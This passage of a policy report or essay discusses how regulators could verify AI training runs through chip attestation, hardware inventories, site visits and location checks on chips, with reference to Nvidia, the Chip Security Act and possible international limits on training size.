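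The signature would not prove that the count included every chip, so a laboratory could run some of its training on unreported machines. It could also evaluate one model and release another unless the statement tied the result to specific weights. The regulator would still need an inventory of the chips, occasional visits and a way to match the evaluated model with the released one.

In 2024 Heim and colleagues judged that nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use. Proving which data had gone into a model was especially hard, and one published method required the laboratory to share sensitive information with the checker. Cloud companies now offer more hardware for confidential computing, and the NIST workshop included a talk by HPE on attestation among several parties. But no frontier developer has publicly proved facts about a complete training run this way. Thiergart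 and colleagues want attestation mainly to protect the weights, so a site built to their draft would have much of the necessary hardware but no ready-made system for reporting to a regulator.

Location may be the first fact about chips that routinely has to be verified. Nvidia plans to make some overseas cloud providers verify where its chips are, according to Lau and colleagues. Congress is considering a similar requirement in the Chip Security Act. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill by early December. A location check would not show what a chip is training, but it would test whether owners, providers and governments can rely on the same small piece of evidence.

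Governments could use the same kinds of evidence to verify compliance with an international agreement on the size of training runs. The standard of proof would have to be higher, because foreign inspectors could not assume that the host government, the provider or the chipmaker was honest. Until inspectors could test the hardware themselves, they would have to rely mostly on counting chips, measuring power use and visiting the site.
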